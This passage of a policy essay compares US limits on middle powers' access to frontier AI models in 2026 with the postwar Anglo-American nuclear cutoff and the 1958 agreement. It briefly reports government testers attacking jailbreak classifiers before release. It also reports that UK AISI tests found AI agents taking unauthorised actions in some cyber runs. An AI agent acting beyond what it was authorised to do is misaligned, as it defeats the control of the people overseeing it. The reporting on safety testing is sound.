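The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of Trump, argues that the June order in effect turned voluntary review into licensing. The best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company gave the model only to a small group of partners. It then waited for the administration to approve a broad launch, which Axios reported on 8 July. OpenAI had good reason to agree, having just watched Anthropic lose its best product. Still, the delay lasted about two weeks and the model then went on general sale, whereas Restricted Data stayed secret until the Atomic Energy Commission chose to release it.

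A closer parallel emerged in December, when The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, also asked them to confine further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

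Here the government was trying to contain knowledge that private companies had produced, which was the purpose of Restricted Data. But the agency had to ask, and the companies could choose how far to comply. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing such research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. For a middle power, withheld research is in one way worse than a withheld model, because a government may not find out that someone has discovered a weakness in its codes, whereas Britain knew within hours that it had lost access to Fable 5.

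### How long could the next cutoff last?

People who think 1946 is the right warning can point out that officials stopped sharing atomic information before Congress required it. In 2026 officials have again acted first, while Congress considers several bills. Even the Center for American Progress wants presidents to have a clear temporary power to restrict AI models, with judicial review and other limits. A major cyberattack, or the theft of a leading model's weights, could make Congress much less careful about those limits.

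Britain appears to have little protection against this. In November an MP asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to Washington about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development on safety grounds. The reply, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), mentioned regular contact and the UK AI Security Institute's testing of models, but did not say whether the two governments had discussed the proposals.

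The case against a twelve-year cutoff is that American companies sell AI all over the world, and no such market existed for atomic bombs in 1946. These companies and their customers can lobby and sue over a ban, whereas Attlee could only write to Truman. The companies would also lose customers under a long ban, and RUSI warns that it would encourage other countries to adopt Chinese open-weight models. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on one.

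AI models also go out of date too quickly for a twelve-year ban on any one of them to matter much. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, less than three months after Mythos 5. A lasting cutoff would more likely be a repeated delay, in which Americans get each new model first and foreigners get it when a better one is already in use.

Commercial incentives probably protect foreign access to some models better than others. Fable 5, a mass-market product, went back on sale worldwide the day after the controls ended. Mythos 5 had the abilities that worried officials and far fewer customers, and its foreign users were still waiting for access. Mythos 5.1 again went only to approved partners, and Anthropic reportedly withheld it from the UK AI Security Institute (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). A middle power can therefore expect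 to keep buying general-purpose models, with occasional interruptions, but it should plan for long exclusion from the models that are best at finding vulnerabilities in its defences.

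## Bargaining with companies that answer to Washington

When Clement Attlee wanted American atomic help in 1950, only the US government could provide it. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford, but only as a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, and it could not have sold Britain any plutonium.

A prime minister who wants access to frontier AI in 2026 can approach Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, all of which want customers. Any of them can refuse, and Washington can block the sale if one agrees. But the US government has no obvious power to make a company sell to foreigners, so a middle power that persuades the White House still has to reach a deal with the company.

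The two decisions are becoming harder to separate. Anthropic used to choose the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI chose those of Daybreak, a similar programme for its own cyber model. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a July CNBC report that both lists would need government approval through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. But after the June order, the companies had good reason to treat a government request as an instruction.

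Middle powers have still found things to offer the companies. Britain has done best, by offering to test their models.

### Britain's testers

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in 2023. AISI cannot block a release or require a company to hand over a model. It could offer companies a team of specialists who would try, at public expense, to break a model before criminals did. AISI reports that in its early days it tested four language models from major companies and carried out several tests before release. It also agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them (AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*).

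The companies got something useful in return. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave several early versions of its jailbreak classifiers to AISI and to the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Government testers attacked the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and Anthropic used what they found to strengthen its defences. The testers also received internal security information and non-public versions of Anthropic's systems, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

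Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, outside testers failed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request (ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*). Washington still issued the June order over a narrower jailbreak, so passing outside tests does not protect a model or its foreign users from such orders.

AISI's biggest success was its April 2026 evaluation of the first Mythos model. Mythos completed a simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, call AISI the only non-American body with early access to Mythos, but Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, writes that a few countries could run evaluations at first. Either way, Britain had results while most of its allies were still asking to see the model.

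Microsoft, Google and xAI also agreed to let both AISI and CAISI test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

Some of the results reflected poorly on the companies. In late July AISI ran 122 cyber tests on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Publishing such findings might make a company less willing to cooperate with a tester, although there is no public evidence that this explains what Anthropic did next.

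### Six weeks in autumn 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, though comparable American organisations did get access. No company had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no reason for its decision, and British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist to align themselves with the Trump administration.

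Testers can still find faults in a model after its launch, but AISI lost a few weeks and the chance to find them before the company settled on its safeguards and customers began using the model. The British government stayed calm in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release only the previous week.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, met Trump in New York the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan (2026), *White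 House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". AISI's early look at GPT-6 Astra seems to conflict with that policy, unless American reviewers had finished with Astra first.

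The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that companies could again give AISI their models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) calls this a big win for Britain, but the win was limited because the companies regained permission to share their models without taking on any obligation to do so.

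OpenAI, at least, has kept working with the institute. On 1 December AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted weakness (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The testers had access to the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers don't get.

### AISI and the wartime scientists

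British physicists joined the Manhattan Project because the Americans found them useful, and American officials stopped sharing information after the war. AISI's access also depends on its usefulness. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, the companies have a reason to keep using it.

But CAISI is growing. It had already run more than 40 evaluations when it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. If Washington insists on testing models first and CAISI can do the work, AISI will provide a second opinion. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, says that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "is unserious". He argues that Washington increasingly treats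 its lead in AI as a security asset. If he is right, American officials may come to see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

AISI is in some ways worse placed than William Penney and his colleagues were. The Quebec Agreement had many faults, but a president had signed it, whereas AISI relies on voluntary cooperation. Penney also came home knowing how to design a bomb, while AISI's staff learn how models fail and how to test them. That expertise is valuable, but it does not enable Britain to train a frontier model.

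On the other hand, testing skill lasts longer than access to any particular model. AISI can run Zero Energy on new models, including those anyone can download, so Britain could keep measuring some dangers even if every American company stopped cooperating. Washington also cannot take away the AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people that, according to Cavanaugh and Singer, has grown up around the institute.

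### Memoranda and public contracts

Governments often record their cooperation with AI companies in a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intentions that courts do not normally enforce. The AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, says it has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Such documents give both sides a plan of work and a reason to keep talking, but they are easy to change. CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI began in 2024, and the parties had renegotiated the underlying memoranda by May 2026 (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)).

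An agreement between governments may not be much stronger. The British and American institutes had promised to share access to models, yet in September the White House asked companies to keep new models from AISI.

Public contracts are enforceable, but a government normally buys a service that the company already sells to others, and a bigger order probably would not get it much more. The best evidence comes from the United States, where Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, effectively blacklisting it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic went to court instead of giving way.

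If the Pentagon could not change Anthropic's terms by taking its business elsewhere, a middle power's health ministry is unlikely to change them by offering a contract. Chatham House suggests that governments use procurement more defensively, by insisting on systems that work with several suppliers' models and negotiating with alternative suppliers before they need them. This would make losing access less disruptive, though it would not win governments earlier access.

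### Investment, sites and power

Chatham House credits the United Arab Emirates' money, energy and geopolitical position with securing the country's access to advanced AI models. The country was the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American programme to build enormous data centres for AI. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the country's arrangement with OpenAI also includes nationwide access to a chatbot.

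Few middle powers can make the same offer. Cavanaugh and Singer report that some British data-centre projects face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection and British industry pays three times the American price for electricity.

The company benefits from the site, but the US government decides who gets the models in an emergency. The June order covered Emiratis along with all other foreigners. Chatham House warns that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to the most advanced models in a crisis. It also sees only a weak link between building AI infrastructure and defending against cyberattacks, so a country could host many chips and still lack the model it needs to protect its hospitals.

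Britain once had a better asset in DeepMind, which was a British company until Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now counts the sale as a major strategic loss, though at the time people took it as a vote of confidence in British AI. Foreign investment brought money and jobs to London, but it also let an American company, which has to obey American export controls, decide who may use DeepMind's models.

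### What regulation has bought

A jurisdiction with a large market can use law to make demands of companies that want to sell there. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to document them. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Hardly any other middle power has comparable rules. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three areas. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Where duties exist, they mostly fall on businesses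 that use AI, which are easier for a national regulator to reach than a laboratory in San Francisco. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample have the power to act on what they find.

The EU's law has not given it the earliest access to new models. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, by which time Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1. Britain, which imposes no such duties on developers, had tested the first Mythos model by April. OpenAI, however, agreed in the spring to give the European Commission access to its cyber model. It may have wanted to please a regulator or to look better than Anthropic, but there isn't enough evidence available to tell which.

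European law also covers only models that companies put on the European market. Staying out of Europe would cost Anthropic a lot of money with a mass-market product such as Fable, but very little with Mythos 5.1, which went only to selected American organisations. The EU therefore has the least leverage over the models its security officials most want to examine.

The EU's rules may still change how companies build models that they sell everywhere, but this is disputed. Christoph, whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that a company can train a single model and write fuller documentation for European customers, so other countries gain little. Iradukunda disagrees, because the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself and making a separate version for each market would be expensive. If Iradukunda is right, Europe has valuable influence over the safety of American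 models, but this doesn't give it a right to use them.

Britain could make testing before release compulsory. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, says an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defends the voluntary system but has not ruled out legislation, according to eWeek. A statute would give AISI the right to test any model sold in Britain. But if Washington told a company not to hand over a model, the company would probably obey and launch the model late in Britain or not at all. Regulation may also reduce goodwill towards Britain. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested after the Mythos 5.1 episode that Britain might get American software earlier if it regulated online speech less.

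### How far can companies defy Washington?

An AI company would be a much more useful partner for a middle power if it could stand up to its own government. The supply-chain dispute is the best evidence that a company can. In August a federal court in California found that a designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Any foreign ministry that pays for access to an American model could raise the same objection.

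The government also needed the company it was punishing. Two months after the Pentagon's designation, the White House was developing guidance that would let agencies get around it and use Anthropic's new models (Axios). Stanciuc reports that American agencies, including the National Security Agency, were testing Mythos for cyber defence and espionage. Anthropic could fight partly because officials wanted its models.

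AI companies can also soften a policy before it takes effect. A draft of the 2 June executive order gave the government 90 days to examine a model before release. After the industry objected, Trump signed a version that allowed 30 (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

In each of these cases, though, the companies were defending their own principles or their own release dates. They have resisted much less on behalf of foreigners. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the September request about AISI. In June OpenAI had likewise agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, after the government's first request that an American AI company restrict a model in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

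On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The two-page document commits the companies to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use;
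- an internal team to check that those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu sums up the other terms as pressing ahead and projecting optimism (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted that the measures might eventually become law. In December the White House said the signatories would appoint outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

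No foreign government signed the accord, although the resulting standards will apply to the models their citizens use. AISI might benefit if companies need more outside evaluators. But a company that has hired an American auditor to satisfy the White House may decide it no longer needs British testers.

### Models that never go on sale

Middle powers' offers to companies are worth most when the companies want to sell, and they may not always want to. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. According to Axios, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic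 said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

A company can profit from a model without selling it, for instance by using it to write software or do research. Foreign customers would then be paying for older models, possibly without knowing how far behind they were, and threatening to take their money elsewhere would not get them the newest ones.

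Skill at testing models might keep more of its value, because a company that doubts its own model's safety has a greater need for people who can examine it. But the US government would probably be especially reluctant to let foreigners see such a model.

### Several sellers and one veto

There is good evidence that competing companies give middle powers more openings than Attlee had. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. OpenAI also agreed to give the European Commission its cyber model months before ENISA could test Mythos 5. Attlee had no rival American bomb-maker to approach when Truman turned him down in April 1946. Chatham House adds that companies care about keeping their customers' trust and avoiding widespread disruption, and that countries could take more advantage of this by negotiating as a bloc.

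The objection to voluntary access is that it is weaker than a treaty, because either the company or Washington can end it. In September the White House approached OpenAI and Anthropic together, so Britain could not play one off against the other. Competition helps a middle power when a company is reluctant, but it helps little when the US government has asked all the leading companies for the same thing.

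The objection seems stronger for the most dangerous models than for ordinary ones. A treaty could commit the US government not to block access, but the companies would still have to agree to provide it, so a middle power would also need contracts, preferably with more than one company. Chatham House recommends agreements between governments that specify guarantees of access and the conditions for suspending them. Given the experience of 1946, it would be sensible to get Congress to approve any such promise.

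Washington has little reason to grant this now, and it could withdraw from a treaty too. But a treaty can require a government to give notice and state its reasons before it ends cooperation. The White House made its September request in private, and the public found out only because Politico reported it.

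## What Britain's independent bomb bought

In July 1958 the United States restored most of the nuclear cooperation it had cut off in 1946. By then Britain had built atomic and hydrogen bombs almost without American help. This history only partly supports the idea that a junior partner shut out of a technology should build it alone, because the leading power will then have little left to protect and may as well share. Congress wrote a version of that idea into law, but Britain waited almost six years after its first atomic test for an agreement, and France got much less after it tested a bomb in 1960.

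### The decision to build

On 25 October 1946, ministers argued about the cost of a uranium enrichment plant, which would be £30–40 million over five years. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, thought the recovering economy could not afford it. According to a British Academy chronology, Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted that "we've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and prevailed.

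Clement Attlee then convened a separate committee, GEN 163, which met only once, on 8 January 1947. He and five other ministers authorised research and development on atomic weapons in strict secrecy. Attlee left out Dalton and Cripps, and *What's the Context* (2022), an article on the British government's history blog, says the absence of spending ministers was no coincidence. Brown places Bevin's remark about the flag at this meeting. The source for the remark is an official, Michael Perrin, whom the BBC quoted 35 years later. The January minutes record Bevin's views in more measured terms. His main argument was that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly".

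Ministers hoped a bomb would win the Americans back, but they wanted one even if the partnership never resumed. In November 1946 Attlee told Bevin that they should not give Washington the impression "that we cannot get on without them". NATO was still more than two years away, so Britain had no formal American promise of protection.

### Six years with a bomb and no agreement

Britain tested a plutonium device off the Australian coast in October 1952. William Penney's team already knew how to design one. According to Norman Dombey and Eric Grove's *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* (London Review of Books, 1992), the main problem was making enough plutonium, for which Britain built reactors at Windscale in north-west England. The first finished bomb reached the Royal Air Force in November 1953, but it was too big for the only jet bomber available. It did not become operational until 1956, with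 a new generation of aircraft.

Britain's 1952 test did not reopen the exchange of weapons information, and in November of that year the Americans tested a prototype of a more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing light ones, which requires temperatures like the sun's. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam, two scientists at Los Alamos, had worked out how to use X-rays from an atomic explosion to compress and ignite a separate stage of fusion fuel before the blast could blow it apart. In 1954 one American hydrogen bomb released the energy of 15 million tons of high explosive, or 15 megatons, compared with 25,000 tons for Britain's 1952 device.

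Winston Churchill's cabinet decided in July 1954 that Britain needed a hydrogen bomb. Churchill thought Britain could not remain an influential world power without the most modern arms, and the military chiefs wanted as much say as possible over how the Americans used their weapons. Brown adds that ministers feared American recklessness as well as a Soviet attack.

Penney did not know the Teller–Ulam method. John Ward, a theoretical physicist who joined the British weapons laboratory at Aldermaston in 1955, says he worked it out in six months. Ward left because he felt Penney did not support him, but other scientists developed the idea and had a design by 1957.

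Britain began its Grapple tests in the Pacific in May 1957. The government described each of the first three explosions as "in the megaton range". Decades later, under pressure from an Australian royal commission, it conceded that the phrase could mean a few hundred thousand tons. Herbert York, an American weapons scientist who watched the first test, put its yield at less than half a megaton. Dombey and Grove conclude that Britain was bluffing about its progress, though they wrote before the government released the yields and relied partly on obituaries, recollections and declassified American papers. Britain did not have to bluff for long, because it exploded two hydrogen bombs of more than a megaton in September 1958.

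### What the 1958 amendment allowed

The 1954 revision of the Atomic Energy Act still kept weapon designs from allies. Eisenhower signed Public Law 85-479 on 2 July 1958. It added section 91c, on the transfer of equipment and material, and section 144c, on information about weapons and military reactors.

Under section 144c, now part of the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* pages, the president may authorise an exchange of weapons data with another country if two conditions hold. The data must be necessary to improve that country's ability to design, develop or make atomic weapons, and the exchange may go ahead only "provided that nation has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Section 91c applied the same test to some transfers but not to others:

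| What the United States could provide | Which allies qualified |
|---|---|
| Information for defence planning, training and compatible delivery systems | Any ally making a substantial contribution to mutual defence |
| Military reactors and their fuel | The same |
| Non-nuclear parts of weapons systems, other than parts of the weapon itself | The same, if the transfer would not significantly help the ally to make weapons |
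| Non-nuclear parts of the weapon itself | Only an ally that had made "substantial progress" |
| Nuclear material for weapons | Only an ally that had made "substantial progress" and needed the material to improve its weapons |
| Weapon design data | Only an ally that had made "substantial progress" and needed the data to improve its weapons |

In every case the president also had to find that cooperation would promote American security without unreasonable risk. Congress normally had 60 days to veto a proposed agreement.

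So the law reserved the most valuable help for allies that had already done much of the work. This made sense for a government that wanted few nuclear states, because helping Britain improve its bombs did not create another one. The Act did not define "substantial progress", but Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* cites an explanation in the 1958 report of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which he served as executive director. Only Britain met the test at the time.

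The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July, the day after the amendment became law. The agreement's preamble repeats the statutory phrase that both countries "have made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The current text, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials compiled in *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2024), covers transfers of design information, weapon parts and nuclear material, but not complete weapons.

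American and British weapons scientists exchanged written reports on their designs in August 1958 and began exchanging blueprints on 15 September, four days after the last of Britain's big tests that month. The American blueprints included those for the B-28 hydrogen bomb, and Britain put its own version into service in 1961.

### British capability, Sputnik or Macmillan?

The wording of the amendment suggests that Britain's weapons programme was decisive, and a meeting in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in late 1957 supports this. British scientists presented their designs while the Americans listened, with a general there to make sure the Americans revealed nothing. According to Dombey and Grove, the Americans were polite about the weapons Britain had already tested, but were impressed by a two-stage hydrogen bomb with a spherical fusion stage. American designers used cylinders, which were easier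 to simulate on their computers.

But Eisenhower had already committed to closer cooperation. He and Harold Macmillan, prime minister since January, authorised the Albuquerque meeting on 24 October 1957 during three days of talks in Washington. They issued their *Declaration of Common Purpose* (1957) the next day, and Eisenhower said he would encourage the "close and fruitful collaboration" of British and American scientists. His advisers knew something of Britain's progress because York had watched a Grapple test in May, but they had not yet seen the design that later impressed American weapons scientists.

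The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, three weeks before the declaration. The launch suggested that Soviet missiles were ahead, and American officials felt vulnerable. Macmillan saw an opportunity and wrote to Eisenhower, "What are we going to do about these Russians?" He then proposed that the two countries pool their efforts. However, the shock of Sputnik can't explain why Britain received weapon designs and West Germany did not, since both belonged to NATO and faced the Soviet Union.

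Macmillan's friendship with Eisenhower, dating from the war, also helped, as did his shrewd negotiating. British officials won over Lewis Strauss, the president's atomic adviser, who had long been less keen on sharing than Eisenhower. But Churchill was also Eisenhower's wartime friend, and he got few practical benefits from the 1954 revision of the law.

Sputnik and Macmillan probably determined when the Americans reopened cooperation, while British capability determined how much they shared. Dombey and Grove think that Congress would have amended the law even if Britain had had no two-stage design to show, but that the Americans would then have shared only atomic bomb designs. If they are right, Britain would have got an agreement anyway, and the money it spent on hydrogen weapons bought better terms.

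### Why France got less

France carried out its first two nuclear tests in early 1960. On 11 April, John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, met French atomic officials in Paris. They asked whether the tests qualified France as a country that had made "substantial progress". McCone replied that the statute and the Joint Committee's report ruled out that conclusion, according to the U.S. State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* (1960).

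The French also offered to let an American mission inspect their work, and asked for help with underground testing. McCone saw no advantage in a mission for the time being. He said that helping France to test would make the United States look insincere at the Geneva disarmament talks. Bertrand Goldschmidt, one of the French officials, asked about enriched uranium for weapons and stressed how expensive France's own enrichment plant would be. McCone thought the answer might be more favourable the following year but promised nothing. His distinction between uranium and design data was hard to reconcile with the law, since section 91c required "substantial progress" for weapons material just as section 144c did for design data.

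The United States was already preparing a smaller offer. On 8 April the commission had authorised negotiations on helping to train French NATO forces to use nuclear weapons (the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*), and the two countries signed an agreement in July 1961. The State Department official who presented it to Congress called it "essentially the same" as those with West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, none of which had a bomb. He also confirmed that the United States still discouraged its NATO allies from developing independent nuclear forces. Article IV of the agreement ruled out transfers of atomic weapons, their non-nuclear parts or nuclear material for them. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961) contains the official's testimony and the full text of the agreement.

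This comparison shows that testing a bomb was not enough, but not why. France had carried out two tests when McCone turned it down, whereas Britain had been testing since 1952 and had an advanced hydrogen-bomb design by the time Congress acted. France was also a more difficult partner, because Charles de Gaulle would not allow American nuclear weapons on French soil.

Later events suggest that politics mattered considerably. In March 1962 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and his deputy discussed whether to help France with missiles, and speculated that France could spend the savings on warheads (Kohler, 1962, *Secretary McNamara's Views on Nuclear Sharing*). In August 1963 John F. Kennedy said categorically that he recognised France as a nuclear power under the Atomic Energy Act, and hinted at American help if France would cooperate in NATO's nuclear defence (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. May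 Offer Nuclear Assistance To France*). The legal obstacle had apparently gone, but de Gaulle did not take up the offer.

France did eventually get some help in secret. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who became president in 1974, wrote in his memoirs that French weapons experts regularly visited the United States and described their research, and the Americans indicated whether it was leading to a dead end. He considered this help invaluable. Denis MacShane recounted Giscard's account in a letter to the London Review of Books, and Dombey and Grove accepted that the Americans had helped France informally. France's bomb therefore brought it some American knowledge, but on much less open terms than Britain received.

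### Suez, Skybolt and the limits of influence

British politicians often said that the bomb gave their country a seat at the top table. An essay from the British Academy notes that they also spoke of influence with the United States but rarely explained how it was supposed to work.

The Suez crisis was an early test of how much influence the bomb gave Britain. In the summer of 1956 the US Air Force decided to share some of its targeting plans with the Royal Air Force, which had begun to receive bombers that could carry British atomic weapons. That autumn Britain and France attacked Egypt, hoping to topple its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and end Egyptian control of the Suez Canal. The United States refused to support them, and the nuclear talks stopped. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hinted at nuclear retaliation against both attackers. Britain's few bombs gave it neither American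 backing nor immunity from Soviet threats, and Anthony Eden's government collapsed soon afterwards.

The 1958 agreement gave Britain better weapons but made it more dependent on American decisions. In 1960 Britain cancelled Blue Streak, its own long-range missile, in favour of Skybolt, an American missile that bombers would launch in flight. Kennedy's administration then cancelled Skybolt, which left Britain without a replacement for Blue Streak.

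At Nassau in the Bahamas in December 1962, Macmillan persuaded a reluctant Kennedy to supply Polaris missiles for British submarines. Kennedy required Britain to commit its Polaris fleet to NATO in return, as Time's *The Cautious Amorist* reported. Kennedy offered France similar terms, but French warheads were too heavy for Polaris, and the United States would have had to change its law to give France the same help as Britain.

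The Nassau deal rescued Macmillan at a low price. The United States also supplied blueprints and non-nuclear parts for the Polaris warhead. The historian Lawrence Freedman, whom Dombey and Grove quote, calls this information an "enormous American subsidy". Dombey and Grove think that without American help on the warheads, Britain would probably have given up Polaris in the financial crisis of 1965. So the independent bomb led to a force that was no longer fully independent, because Britain could afford it only with American help.

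American help also limited what Britain could do with other partners. Under the Mutual Defence Agreement, neither country may pass on the other's information without permission. After years of joint work, it was hard to prove that any British warhead contained no American ideas. In the early 1970s the prime minister, Edward Heath, was interested in working with France on nuclear weapons, but his defence secretary, Lord Carrington, persuaded him to drop the idea because of the restrictions on American information. Dombey and Grove believe that Nassau was an important reason for de Gaulle's veto of Britain's entry to the European Community in January 1963. MacShane disagreed, arguing that de Gaulle mainly doubted Britain's commitment to Europe.

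Britain could sometimes resist American pressure. In the late 1960s it wanted to build a civilian uranium enrichment plant with West Germany and the Netherlands. Washington claimed that some of the British components used American information, although the components differed substantially from the American designs. Britain rejected the claim, and the three countries went ahead in 1970.

### Conditions behind the bargain

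The agreement has lasted much longer than any of the wartime promises. In 2024 the two governments removed the expiry date from its provisions on transferring equipment and material, so the whole agreement now runs indefinitely. The same amendment makes cooperation on naval reactors more reciprocal. In his *Letter to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate*, Joe Biden justified the amendment partly by Britain's continued commitment of its nuclear forces to NATO. But each country still decides whether a particular exchange is in its own security interest.

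Britain's strategy depended on a technical threshold that it could cross and stay above. The threshold rose once, when the hydrogen bomb made Britain's first weapon look outdated within weeks of its test. There has been no comparable leap since, so Britain did not have to meet a new standard every few years.

The weapons also stayed useful for a long time. The WE-177, a British hydrogen bomb that entered service in 1966, was still in use when Dombey and Grove wrote in 1992. A country could justify a very expensive programme if the results lasted for decades, which is hard to achieve with a sovereign AI model.

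Finally, the Americans gained from pooling nuclear resources with Britain. Under a joint strike plan, British bombers would have gone in first to clear the way for American attacks on the main targets. Britain also provided bases for 60 American Thor missiles. American scientists wanted to learn about Britain's spherical fusion stages and small atomic devices, and Dombey and Grove think the B-61, a later American bomb, drew on a British design. France had a bomb too, but de Gaulle was unwilling to commit it to an American plan.

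## Whether a sovereign frontier model buys a seat at the table

Britain's bomb helped it win back American cooperation in 1958, and several governments now hope that an AI model of their own could do something similar. A sovereign model is one that a state, or a company under its jurisdiction, can train, run and change without foreign permission. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, thinks Britain needs its own AI so that it does not depend on foreign systems that others could cut off.

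Nuclear weapons suited a junior partner because they stayed useful for decades once developed, even a modest arsenal could deter an attack, and from 1958 American law rewarded allies that had made "substantial progress" in developing them. An AI model ages quickly, loses much of its value if a rival has a better one, and gives its owner no legal claim on the United States. Other reasons for wanting a model are easier to defend than influence in Washington.

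### What "sovereign" can mean

Governments are investing billions in digital sovereignty without much clarity about how much control they can get, according to IPPR's *Locked in*. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, apply four senses of the word from political science:

- Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border, such as citizens' data on its way to foreign servers.
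- Domestic sovereignty is a state's effective authority at home, including authority over data and infrastructure.
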